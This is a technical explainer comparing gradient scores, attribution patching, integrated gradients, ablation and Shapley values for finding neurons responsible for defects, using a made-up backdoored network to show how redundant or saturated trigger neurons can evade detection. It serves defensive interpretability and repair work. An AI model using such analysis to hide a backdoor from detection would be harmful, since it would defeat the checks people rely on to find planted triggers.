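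W_diff is the part of this formula closest to a correlation. Many weights changed during that round of training, and a large change in one of them doesn't show that it caused the new mistakes. The gradients give information about how the weight affects the output.

### The derivative as an intervention

Sun and colleagues' claim that gradients rest on statistical correlations doesn't fit the definition of a derivative. With the weights and the input fixed,

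∂y/∂x = lim (ε → 0) [y(x₀ + ε) − y(x₀)] / ε

The term y(x₀ + ε) is the defect measure under the intervention do(x = x₀ + ε). The derivative is therefore the effect of an intervention divided by the intervention's size, as that size goes to zero. The backward pass includes every path from the neuron to the output, so the gradient captures the total effect through later neurons, as an intervention does.

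Chattopadhyay and colleagues write almost the same equation. For a single input, they define the individual causal effect of setting x to α as the output with x at α minus the output without the intervention. They then set α to the neuron's current value plus ε and divide by ε, which gives the partial derivative. They add that researchers sometimes use the derivative of the interventional expectation to approximate the average causal effect of a continuous variable.

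A derivative exists for a single input, whereas a correlation needs a collection of inputs over which two quantities vary. In the medicine example, age affected both who took the medicine and who recovered. A derivative can't be confounded in this way, because differentiating with respect to one neuron holds the input and the other neurons in that layer fixed. Averaging derivatives over many inputs gives an average of small causal effects.

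### Scores that do measure correlation

Some scores for neurons really are correlational. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapted the programmers' fault localization described earlier. In their version, an input "hits" a neuron if it raises the activation above a threshold. They count four things for each hidden neuron:

- a_f, the number of inputs on which the neuron is active and the network is wrong;
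- a_s, the number on which it is active and the network is right;
- n_f, the number on which it is inactive and the network is wrong;
- n_s, the number on which it is inactive and the network is right.

Three formulas from software testing, with the exponent in the last one set to 3, turn these counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = [a_f / (a_f + n_f)] / [a_f / (a_f + n_f) + a_s / (a_s + n_s)]

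Ochiai = a_f / √[(a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s)]

D* = a_f³ / (a_s + n_f)

Suppose a network gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong, and a neuron is active on 9 of those and on 9 of the other 90. Its scores are 0.9, 0.67 and 72.9. A second neuron with the same activations but outgoing weights of zero gets the same three scores, although its derivative is zero and no intervention on it could change the output. Conversely, a neuron that is active on every input scores only 0.5 on Tarantula, even if it causes all ten mistakes. Eniser and colleagues describe a suspiciousness measure as a way to derive correlations between a neuron's behaviour and the pattern of failures.

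They tested the scores by slightly altering correctly classified images to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons. When they selected ten neurons in one of the digit networks, accuracy on the altered images was between 0.20 and 0.23, compared with 0.75 when they selected neurons at random. This shows that the scores are useful, but altering an image changes other neurons too, so the selected ones may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, targeting the neurons that D* selected did not reduce accuracy significantly more than targeting random ones.

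Later versions still count. In *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, Rashedi and Schupp speed up the counting by processing a whole layer at once and restrict it to samples of one class. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) look for suspicious pathways through several layers. Before counting, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among neurons in proportion to their contributions. This should exclude a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, but the suspiciousness of the remaining neurons still comes from the counts.

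Dhamdhere and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a derivative adds to activation alone. In an image-recognition network, they switched off filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image, one at a time and measured the fall in the predicted label's score. They tested the ten filters that each method ranked highest on each of 100 images. The correlation between the method's score and the measured fall was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. The researchers caution that removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative, which favours activation times gradient. That is a good reason not to conclude that it beats conductance. The similarity also makes it harder to defend the claim that a gradient is only a correlation, because removing a filter is an intervention.

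### Where a gradient and an average causal effect part

The two kinds of score are connected by a formula from basic calculus. If y changes continuously with x, the average causal effect of moving the neuron from β₀ to β₁ is

E[y | do(x = β₁)] − E[y | do(x = β₀)] = ∫ E[∂y/∂x | do(x = β)] dβ

with the integral running from β₀ to β₁. At each forced value, the engineer averages the derivative over the inputs, then adds up these averages over the range. A complete set of derivatives therefore contains the average causal effect. The usual gradient score uses much less: one derivative per input, at the neuron's own activation. If y is curved, that derivative may be a poor guide to a large change.

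Scores for single inputs also differ from averages. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1000. The derivative is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, yet they say that x₂ contributed more to the result of 5000. Both derivatives are correct for small changes, but which variable contributed more depends on the reference value used for comparison. Setting either variable to 0 removes all 5000, and activation times gradient also gives both variables 5000. If the reference is 1, x₂ contributed more, because setting x₂ to 1 removes 4995 and setting x₁ to 1 removes 4000.

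Chattopadhyay and colleagues direct their main example at integrated gradients, which they consider perhaps the closest of the existing methods to capturing causal influence. They use the function f = ab with the reference (2, 2). The method scores a at about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100). They call this misleading, since a is 3 both times and has the same reference. They say that b is responsible for the entire change in the output and that the values of other inputs bias the scores.

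On the path from (2, 2) to (3, 5), the derivative with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5, and a moves by 1, so a scores 3.5. On the path to (3, 100), b averages 51, so a scores 51. The effect of a also differs between the two cases, since moving a from 2 to 3 raises f by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100. If b stays at its reference value of 2, the same move raises f by only 2. Each score is halfway between the effect at the reference and the effect at the actual input, because the method splits the interaction equally between a and b.

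So this interaction is real, and it would be odd for a score describing one input to leave it out. Chattopadhyay and colleagues are right that b accounts for the whole difference between the two inputs, but the scores they criticize compare each input with (2, 2). If the reference is (3, 5) and the input is (3, 100), integrated gradients assign 0 to a and 285 to b, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues would want.

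Their objection is stronger against treating a score from one input as a general fact about a neuron. If the two inputs are equally common, b averages 52.5, so moving a from 2 to 3 has an average causal effect of 52.5. The average derivative is the same because f is linear in a. This average is a better summary over both inputs, but it doesn't show that the effect is 5 on the first and 100 on the second. If a defect appears only on inputs like the second, an engineer looking for its source would want to know the effect on those inputs.

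The scores may also measure effects on different quantities. CARE's fairness measure is the gap between the network's outputs for two records, while Arachne differentiates the loss on wrong answers, and other gradient methods often differentiate the score of a single class. Take a network whose score for a favourable prediction is 0.5 + 0.3a + 0.4c, where a is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and c reflects work experience, which is the same in both records. The derivative is larger for c (0.4) than for a (0.3), although c contributes nothing to the gap. Attribution patching on the pair gives 0.3 for a and 0 for c, because it multiplies the same derivatives by the change between the two records. An experiment that compares an average causal effect on the gap with a gradient of the loss can't show which kind of score is better, because it changes the quantity as well as the method.

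The claim that a gradient is only a correlation is true in a narrower sense, since a gradient score can miss the effect of a large change, and a score from a few inputs may not hold for others. Correlations that a network learned from its data affect both its gradients and its average causal effects, because both describe the network as it is. Where gradients led to worse repairs in the experiments with CARE, the cause is more likely to be the size of the change, the choice of inputs or the quantity differentiated than a confusion of correlation with causation.

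## When gradients rank the wrong neurons first

A derivative gives the effect of a small change, but a repair may have to make a large one. A made-up network with a backdoor shows how far apart the two can be. Its defect measure, the score of the attacker's label, is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a) + 0.3b

Neuron a is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Neuron b responds to ordinary features of the attacker's class and averages 0.5 with or without the trigger. Neuron c always has the same activation as a but has no outgoing weight. The term ReLU(1 − 2a) is the activation of a later neuron, r, which suppresses the attacker's label. On clean images, r is 1 and y averages 0.15. The trigger switches a on, which switches r off and raises the average of y to 1.15.

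| Score on triggered inputs | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Fall in y when set to zero | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Correlation with the trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient and activation times gradient both rank b first. They give a, which carries the whole backdoor, the same score as c, which does nothing. An engineer who relied on these rankings and set b to zero would lower y from 1.15 to 1, leave the backdoor working, and make the network worse at recognizing genuine members of the attacker's class. Ranking by correlation fails differently, because it places c level with a.

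The gradient misses a because of saturation. On a triggered image the sum inside r is −1, so r stays at zero unless a falls below 0.5. The derivative with respect to a is zero, which correctly reflects that a small change in a does nothing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this criticism of gradients and extend it to small perturbations, which also fail where the function is flat.

On clean images the ranking changes, because a is 0 and r is active, which makes the derivative 2 for a and 0.3 for b. A defender who had never seen the trigger could find a this way. Activation times gradient would still miss a, because it multiplies the derivative by a's activation, which is 0. Attribution patching from the clean image to the triggered one scores a at 2, which is twice the true effect but still ranks a first. Patching in the opposite direction scores a at 0.

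Clean inputs aren't always the better choice. If the backdoor were ReLU(2a − 1), y would still rise by 1 with the trigger, but the derivative with respect to a would be 0 on clean images and 2 on triggered ones. With ReLU(4a − 1) − ReLU(4a − 2), the derivative would be 0 on both, because y rises only while a is between 0.25 and 0.5. Setting a to its other value measures the full effect in all three cases. Integrated gradients do too, as long as enough sampled points fall on the steep part of the path.

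### Saturation in language models

Attention, the part of a language model that passes information between words, saturates in a similar way. An attention head computes a "query" for the current word and a "key" for each word it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the higher that word's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and it is nearly flat where a weight is close to 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only once its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 7, which takes the weight to roughly 0.5, but the derivative at the starting point predicts that the weight will increase by only 0.007.

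Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for this failure in Pythia, a family of open language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One of their prompt pairs asks for the country of Barcelona and the country of Beijing. They ranked the activations by activation patching, with the log probability of the right answer as y, and compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching. In the largest model, attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys very low. Replacing many of these changed the attention weights a great deal, as one would expect if saturation were the cause.

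An improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs. The same idea corrects the estimate for neuron a. Setting a to 0 on a triggered image changes r from 0 to 1, and the derivative of y with respect to r is −1, so the estimated change in y is −1. This estimate is exact because the only flat function is the step right after a, which is recomputed instead of approximated with the gradient.

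In a deep network, though, the trouble may lie much further along. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where δ is the change in the activation and H holds the second derivatives of y with respect to it. These second derivatives depend on everything between the component and the output. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang count AtP* among the fixes that use only local information. That undersells it a little, since AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly, but it does leave later steps uncorrected.

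Their own remedy calculates δᵀHδ through the rest of the network, so one estimate takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They split large changes into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

In the small backdoored network, a one-step correction would not help, because the second derivative, like the first, is zero on the flat part of a ReLU. Going from a = 1 to a = 0 in five steps uses the derivative at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The derivative is 0 at the first three points and 2 at the last two, so the estimated fall in y is 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8, close to the true fall of 1. The error bounds assume smooth activation functions, which many language models use, so the bounds don't cover a ReLU network like this one.

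Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign that requires no patching, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. If this ratio is near 1, the estimate could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. They treat an estimate of exactly zero, which both a and c have, as unreliable. In a ReLU network, that rule could flag many neurons, most of them as harmless as c.

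### Effects that cancel

A signed score can be zero because large positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the backdoored network has another neuron, d, which is 1 on every triggered image and raises y by 0.8 on half of them and lowers it by 0.8 on the other half. The average derivative with respect to d is zero, and so is the average causal effect of setting d to zero. Taking the absolute value on each image before averaging gives 0.8 for both.

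Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their gradient estimates, but after averaging the true effects. They do this to avoid overlooking neurons, but it means that the estimate and its target are slightly different quantities. An engineer also has to choose when to take absolute values. The signed average suits predicting how a change will shift y overall. It's less suitable for finding neurons that do harm on particular images, since d would never appear on the list.

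Effects can also cancel on a single input, between different paths through the network. Suppose a neuron raises y by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too small.

The remedy in AtP* is a procedure called GradDrop. It recalculates the gradient once for each layer, each time setting to zero the part that passes through that layer, and combines the results:

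score = [ |estimate without layer 1| + … + |estimate without layer L| ] / (L − 1)

Suppose the network in the example has five layers, with the neuron in layer 1 and its indirect path running through layer 3. Dropping layer 3 gives an estimate of 1, dropping layer 2, 4 or 5 gives 0.01, and dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0. The score is 1.03 / 4, or about 0.26. This is too high, but the neuron now ranks high enough for someone to test it with a real intervention. The boost would be smaller in a network with many layers, because only one term in the sum avoids the cancellation.

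On the Barcelona prompts, GradDrop moved three badly underrated neurons of the 12-billion-parameter model up the ranking. To check that cancellation was the reason, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well, since a direct effect several times the total means that indirect effects cancel most of it. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect paths.

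This cancellation depended on the prompts, and averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many prompts, and the full AtP* for a single pair. Repair normally involves averaging over many inputs, so plain attribution patching, which takes less compute, may be good enough.

They also use both methods only to decide which neurons to patch first, then measure the true effects by patching. Patching every neuron one by one would take far too many runs, since a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching found the components with the largest true effects in fewer runs than every other shortcut they tried, including patching random subsets and fixed blocks.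 AtP* did better still at finding the last few that attribution patching had missed.

Patching quickly exposes neurons that are ranked too high, but it misses any neuron that nobody tests, so they also propose a check for missed neurons. They set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the average change in y when a component is in the subset with the average when it isn't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the ranking has missed. In the small backdoored network, such a check would catch neuron a even on triggered images, where its gradient is zero.

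### Interactions, and neurons that hardly move

Some neurons matter only in combination. If the backdoor is instead ReLU(a + e − 1), where e is a second neuron that is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, both derivatives are zero on clean images. Forcing either neuron to 1 changes nothing, but forcing both to 1 raises y by 1. On triggered images each neuron has a derivative of 1, and removing either one removes the whole backdoor, so their separate effects add up to 2. Integrated gradients move both neurons together and give each 0.5.

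Testing every pair would find such a combination, but the census network's 139 hidden neurons already form 9,591 pairs. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn a score for each component. At each training step, they pick a random number k, leave roughly the k highest-scoring components alone, and move the others towards their activations on a contrasting input. They then adjust all the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The first adjustment is equivalent to a gradient multiplied by a change in activation. Unlike a score from a single backward pass, later adjustments also reflect which other components have already moved.

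The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour. It keeps only the top-ranked parts intact and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. The method's winning entry, which ranked connections between components, scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. A score of 1 means that the whole preference survives, so 5.6 means that the selected parts exaggerate it. Arora and colleagues themselves criticize the metric for this and propose another that counts how often the model still prefers the right answer.

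A raw gradient also ignores how much a neuron's activation varies in practice. If neuron b had a weight of 3 and its activation stayed between 0.50 and 0.51, its derivative of 3 would rank it above neuron a even on clean images, although that variation could change y by only 0.03. Attribution patching gives b a score of zero because its activation is the same on a clean image and on that image with the trigger.

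### Replacing or correcting the gradient

Language models contain another source of misleading derivatives. Between layers they normalize the activations, dividing each one by a measure of their overall size. A simplified version with one large activation x is

x / √(x² + 1)

At x = 10 the output is 0.995, and setting x to zero removes all of it. Activation times gradient gives only 0.01, because the derivative is about 0.001. The derivative is so small because raising x raises the divisor by almost the same proportion.

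In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat the divisor as a constant, so the estimate in the example becomes 10 / 10.05, the correct 0.995. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), works like attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It also simplifies the activation functions. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor fixed. If a later neuron's input rises from −1 to 1, GELU's output rises by 1. The estimate from the ordinary derivative at −1 is a fall of 0.17, because GELU dips slightly below zero there. RelP's estimate is a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

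RelP would not find neuron a on triggered images, where a still scores zero because r is off. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 when it is active and by 0 when it isn't. RelP holds that factor fixed, which gives the ordinary derivative again.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives an object to another, with the two names swapped within each pair. The model has to name the recipient, and y is the difference between its scores for the two names. They compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching in eight models, for the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and the residual stream. The MLP layers contain the model's hidden neurons, and the residual stream is the running total that layers add to. Each entry in the table shows the correlation with activation patching,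 first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
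| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it isn't clear how well it would work in even larger models.

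The correlation of 0.006 for GPT-2 large was measured on the outputs of whole layers. Kramár and colleagues expect attribution patching to work better on single neurons, because small components behave more linearly. One bad estimate can also sharply lower such a correlation, and in GPT-2 small, attribution patching was particularly poor for the first MLP layer. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single neurons in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a study of how Pythia models match verbs to their subjects. They treat RelP's ranking as a "hypothesis generator" and test the highest-ranked neurons with interventions.

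Another approach is to keep the gradient and measure its errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that many errors on any one prompt had the same sign. They therefore patched a small sample of components, found the median error, and added it to the estimates for the components they hadn't patched. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same time to check only the largest estimates.

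Adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged, so this correction helps less with choosing neurons than one might expect from the numbers. Zhang and colleagues also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, which can change the order. It reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% when models completed factual statements. However, these components were attention heads, and the errors of one model may not resemble those of another. In a test on models that control robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a case where attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change to the instructions, while activation patching gave a negative one. It concludes that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model.

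### Differentiating the wrong quantity

Part of the reason b came first in the original table is that y is the score of the attacker's label. That label is also a genuine class, and b provides legitimate evidence for it. The backdoor itself is the rise that the trigger causes:

D = y(with trigger) − y(without trigger)

Neuron b contributes 0.15 to both terms, so it drops out of D, while a contributes 1.

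Even with the right quantity, a small step can go in an unhelpful direction. Raising a slightly in both versions of an image doesn't change the triggered score but raises the clean score at a rate of 2, so D shrinks only because the model does worse on the clean image. A fairness gap can close in the same way if the favoured group's scores fall. Checking each score as well as their difference would reveal this.

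Some defect measures have no useful derivative. Suppose 98 out of 100 triggered images get the attacker's label. A tiny change to a neuron almost never changes any of those labels, so the derivative of the count is zero for every neuron, except at the exact point where a label flips, where it doesn't exist. An intervention still works, because the engineer can force the neuron to a new value and count again.

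To use gradients anyway, the engineer needs a smooth substitute for the count. The probability p of the attacker's label is a poor choice because it flattens out near 1. Its derivative with respect to the label's own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999, and a successful backdoor is likely to push p that high. The difference between the raw scores of the attacker's label and the correct label doesn't flatten out. Kramár and colleagues warn that such a difference may make attribution patching look better than it is, because the difference is linear in the model's final scores, and they used log probability for their reported results. When the measure is a judge's verdict, such as whether a model refused a request, Arora and colleagues train their scores with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require differentiating the judge.

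### The recurrent-network test

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared their average causal effects with integrated gradients, using the same recurrent network on which they had checked those effects. They drew the first three items of each sequence from values around 1 for one class and around −1 for the other, and the remaining items from values around 0. The network classified 98.94% of sequences correctly. The table adds integrated gradients to the earlier results.

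| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by noise, per million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |
| Average causal effect | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use the third item and that integrated gradients wrongly give it credit. But integrated gradients rank the first item ahead of the second, as the noise test does, so they agree with that test's ranking better than the average causal effect does. The average causal effect may be closer to the changes in the output's value. Noise in the second item raised the average test error from 0.01059 to 0.01072, while noise in the first raised it only to 0.01068. This error can't be just the share of wrong answers, because nine changed answers in a million couldn't have raised it that much.

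They attribute the third item's score of 0.20 to "biases induced by strong correlations between input features". The first three items are indeed correlated, because they nearly always have the same sign. But integrated gradients depend only on the network's function, the input and the reference. Changing the rest of the data to make the three items uncorrelated would not change the score for a given sequence. Correlations can influence the score only through training, by affecting which function the network learns.

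If that function ignored the third item, its derivative with respect to that item would be zero everywhere on the path, and the score would be zero however strong the correlations were. A score of 0.20 therefore means that the output depends on the third item somewhere along the path, unless there was a mistake in the code.

This is compatible with the noise test. For example, the function min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Replacing the third item with 0 doesn't change the output, because the other two sum to 2. Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) still give each item a third of the credit, because near the start of the path the sum is below 1 and increasing any item raises the output. The recurrent network may have used the third item as a similar backup. Such redundancy also causes problems for interventions.

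The evidence that the network ignores the third item is also weaker than it looks. The noise was centred on 0, which made the item neutral. A value of −1 among items near 1 would be a harder test because it would contradict the others. The published comparison shows only positive contributions, so the third item's average causal effect of 0 could be a negative score that the researchers set to 0.

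A better objection, almost the opposite of theirs, is that integrated gradients don't account for correlations. From a reference of zero, the path runs through sequences whose first three items are all close to zero, which are rare in the data. Some of the third item's score may therefore describe behaviour that hardly ever occurs in use. That is a flaw if the goal is to predict the network's present answers, but an engineer planning to weaken the network's response to the first two items would want to know that the third could take over.

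## When average causal effects rank the wrong neurons first

An intervention can miss a neuron when other neurons do the same job. Suppose two neurons, a₁ and a₂, both detect a backdoor's trigger, and the score of the attacker's label is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a₁ − 2a₂)

Both neurons are 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on clean ones, so the trigger raises y from 0 to 1. On a triggered input, setting either a₁ or a₂ to zero changes the sum inside the ReLU from −3 to −1, which leaves y at 1. Setting both to zero lowers y to 0. An engineer who ablates one neuron at a time would give each a score of 0, the same as a neuron with no outgoing weights, although together they cause the whole backdoor effect.

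Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the definition of "cause" behind such tests. The philosopher David Lewis held that an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. When two causes are each sufficient, removing only one doesn't prevent the event, so the event depends on neither. Lewis accepted that an event can have a cause without depending on it in this sense. Mueller argues that counterfactual interventions will systematically miss such causes. More data doesn't help, since a₁ would still score 0 after a million triggered images.

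Testing in the other direction helps here, because forcing a₁ to 1 on a clean input raises y by 1. The backdoor ReLU(a + e − 1) from the previous section needs both of its neurons, so forcing only one of them to 1 on a clean input has no effect, but turning either one off on a triggered input disables the backdoor.

| | Either neuron is enough | The backdoor needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in y when one is set to 0 on triggered inputs | 0 | 1 |
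| Rise in y when one is set to 1 on clean inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, per neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neurons that a repair must disable | both | either one |

Both tests miss some combinations of neurons. If a backdoor has three trigger detectors and works whenever at least two are on, switching one off for triggered inputs changes nothing, and neither does switching one on for clean inputs.

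### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network, we ablate every neuron and then restore them one at a time in random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in y when we restore it, taken over all possible orders. Restoring a₁ raises y from 0 to 1 if it comes before a₂ and adds nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.5. Each of the three detectors has a value of 1/3, because restoring a detector adds 1 only when it is the second of the three to be restored.

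Written as a formula for n neurons, the value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum is over every set S of neurons that excludes i. V(S) is the defect measure when only the neurons in S are intact, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The Shapley value is the only division of the total that gives nothing to a neuron that never changes V, gives equal shares to interchangeable neurons, and, when y is the sum of two measures, gives each neuron the sum of its shares for those measures.

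Integrated gradients agree with it in the two-neuron example because they also move the neurons together. The ReLU is active for the first quarter of the path from zero, where the derivative with respect to each neuron is 2, so each neuron's attribution is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly is infeasible for a real network. For one neuron in the census network, the sum has 2¹³⁸ terms, about 3 × 10⁴¹. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimate it by sampling. They remove filters from an intact network in random order and record the change in performance each time. Once the network performs below a set level, they stop and count the remaining changes as zero. They also keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only those whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. Each of these two shortcuts reduces the work roughly tenfold. Even so,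 scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty at random made no difference. In tests on single classes, Neuron Shapley found critical filters more effectively than conductance did. It also did better than removing filters one at a time, as one would expect if some filters overlap. When both methods used the same 25 images, removing the top ten filters for the class "carousel" left 20% accuracy on that class with Neuron Shapley and 64% with conductance. However, Neuron Shapley scored filters by their contribution to accuracy, while conductance scored them by their contribution to the network's outputs.

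The Shapley value has two weaknesses for choosing neurons to repair. It is 0.5 in both columns of the table above, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to disable one neuron or two. It also splits the credit among neurons that do the same thing, so each one's score shrinks as their number grows. If ten neurons can each set off the backdoor, each gets 0.1, which is less than the 0.15 that neuron b received in the previous section for its legitimate evidence. A list of the highest scores would then put b first and might leave out the backdoor neurons.

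### Effects that differ between inputs

Averaging can hide a neuron even when nothing else duplicates its function. For example, the effects of neuron d in the previous section cancel across inputs. SODA would miss it too, because its score averages the effects before taking the absolute value.

A score of zero is misleading if the repair can change when the neuron is active. Such a repair could leave the neuron active for inputs where it helps and suppress it for the others.

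Taking absolute values before averaging would reveal the neuron, but it would also stop small harmless effects from cancelling out. A neuron that moves y up or down by 0.05 on every input has a mean absolute effect of 0.05. A neuron that adds 1 to the defect, but only on the 1% of inputs that contain a trigger, scores 0.01 with or without absolute values. Averaging over only the triggered inputs would raise its score to 1, so for rare defects the choice of inputs can matter more than whether absolute values are used.

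### States the network never reaches

Holding one neuron fixed while the others vary can create combinations of activations that no input produces. Suppose that

y = ReLU(u − v)

and that neurons u and v are equal on every input, with any value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The defect never occurs in use, because u − v is always zero. Ablating either neuron breaks the match, and the average rise in y depends on the forced value.

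| Forced value | Rise when forcing u | Rise when forcing v |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Value from another input, chosen at random | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Zero ablation makes v look important and u irrelevant, while the two neurons look alike in the other two rows. The neurons take all the forced values in normal use, but never in this combination. These effects are real and show that changing v alone could create a defect, but they don't help explain a defect the network already has.

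The Shapley value is especially prone to this problem because it averages over networks with many neurons missing. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random broke the network, so they could ignore the rest of each removal sequence.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a case in which the forced value can reverse the sign of an effect. The cause is normalization, which divides the final activations by their overall size, S. Ablating an attention head usually makes the total smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains grows. If the head acts only through the final total, the change in the right word's score is

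(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the old score is 20, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Setting the head to zero changes the score by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.3, or about +0.09, so the ablation makes the right word more likely even though the head had been adding to its score. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases after zeroing a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where no later layer could have caused them.

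They also compared forced values on the words where another head in that layer contributed most. Zero ablation reduced S in every case, mean ablation in 98.75%, and patching in a value from unrelated text in 90.66%. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, which disturbs S the most, or to hold S fixed during the test.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make up for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* describes this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared the fall in the chosen word's score with the layer's direct effect, the amount the layer itself adds to that score.

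"The Hydra Effect" found that when a layer that mattered was removed from a language model, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the chosen word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training and that had earlier been proposed as the reason models learn to compensate this way.

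Compensation changes a ranking only if it is uneven. If later layers restored 70% of every effect, all the scores would shrink but the order would stay the same. But suppose one neuron adds 1.0 to the defect and another adds 0.4. If later layers restored 70% of the first neuron's effect after ablation and none of the second's, their ablation scores would be 0.3 and 0.4, and the smaller contributor would rank first.

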